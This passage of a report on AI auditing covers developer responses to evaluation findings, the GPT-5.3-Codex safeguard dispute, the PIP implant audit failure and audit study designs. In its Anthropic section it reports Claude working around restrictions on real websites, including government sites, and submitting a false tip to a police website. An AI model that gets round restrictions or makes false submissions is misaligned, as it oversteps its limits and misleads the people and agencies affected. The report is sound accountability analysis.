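4. Of the 179, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

To count as a response, a measure had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings but had taken binding action on only one.

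The 86% is easy to misread because the definition of a response is strict. A developer would count as not having responded if it fixed a weakness within a day but told only the evaluator, or if it announced a new filter without mentioning who had found the problem. The 154 findings therefore can't be taken as a count of hazards that developers ignored. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this silence, since a detailed announcement can help attackers before every customer has the fix.

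The definition may also be too loose for judging robustness, because a company could meet it by documenting a new safeguard and crediting the evaluator, even if the safeguard doesn't work. Without a retest like the refund auditor's, a public response shows that the developer acted, but not that the model became harder to attack.

The study is still good evidence of a gap in accountability, because outsiders usually cannot find out how a developer handled a serious finding. The researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up would make developers' responses more consistent.

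Most published test results come from AI developers themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, and classifies 68% as internal. Developers also funded some of the third-party organisations that helped evaluate their models.

### Safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can discover failures in its safeguards before any auditor does. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

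In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic said the incidents had minimal overall impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic ran this investigation itself, so it covers only the actions the company found. An empty incident log in August would have been misleading, so a staged incident would have tested detection better than the log.

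The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was about what a written safeguard required. OpenAI had classified the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required for such a model.

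OpenAI denied the violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

The dispute does not show that the model was unsafe or that OpenAI broke the law. An independent auditor would have needed to decide first what the rule meant, preferably from documents written before the release. If OpenAI's reading was right, the auditor would then have needed to check whether the indirect tests were good enough to rule out long-range autonomy. SB 53 requires no such audit, so outsiders had to argue from the published framework and OpenAI's explanation.

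### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. EU medical device rules at the time required a notified body to approve and periodically inspect the company's quality system. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, did this from the late 1990s. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

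PIP had hidden the switch. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, which gave staff time to remove the evidence. It never examined the implants themselves or PIP's business records. Purchase records might have shown that the company was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it should have checked the delivery notes and invoices. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too and that its job was to assess the quality system, not to inspect implants. A German court asked the EU Court of Justice what the Medical Devices Directive required.

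In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to fulfil their obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left the conditions under which those people can claim damages to national law.

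Ms Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The courts applied different national liability rules to different claimants, so the outcomes do not directly contradict each other.

A duty that begins only when there is evidence of a problem has a weakness, because an auditor who checks little is less likely to find any. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices therefore requires unannounced audits at least once every five years and tests of product samples. Annex VII of the AI Act does not require unannounced audits. In *Schmitt*, the Court was interpreting a different law, so the ruling does not settle what a notified body must do under the AI Act.

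Someone who bought ten PIP implants through ordinary clinics and had a laboratory analyse the gel could have discovered the fraud without the company's cooperation. The refund auditor can similarly test the refund agent by sending requests from ordinary customer accounts. But PIP is an extreme example because the company lied about what it was selling, whereas the refund company's records may all be genuine.

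### Whether audited systems fail less often

None of the research on these audits compares the failure rates of audited AI systems with those of similar unaudited systems. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced or increased discrimination, because they do not know which employers use the tools. Gerchick and colleagues found audit reports from both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, but without version numbers they often could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool was different or because the auditor had used different data. The DSA figures track auditors' opinions, and the Belfer study tracks companies' public responses.

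Simply comparing companies that hire auditors with those that don't would be a misleading test of whether audits work. Careful companies may be more likely to hire an auditor, which would make audits look effective even if they changed nothing. Audits also uncover failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, so audited companies could appear to have more problems.

A better study would randomly choose which companies get an audit, then test both groups' systems a year later on the same hidden cases. If 30% of unaudited refund agents exceeded their wrong-payment limit and only 15% of audited ones did, researchers would need about 120 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

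*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that came close to this design. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

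The comparison factories also had ordinary audits, so the experiment shows that more independent audits can reduce failures further, but not how much ordinary audits reduce them compared with no audits. Pollution is also easier to measure than an AI agent's resistance to deception. The local regulator could punish factories that exceeded the limit, whereas a company may be free to ignore an honest audit report on its refund agent.
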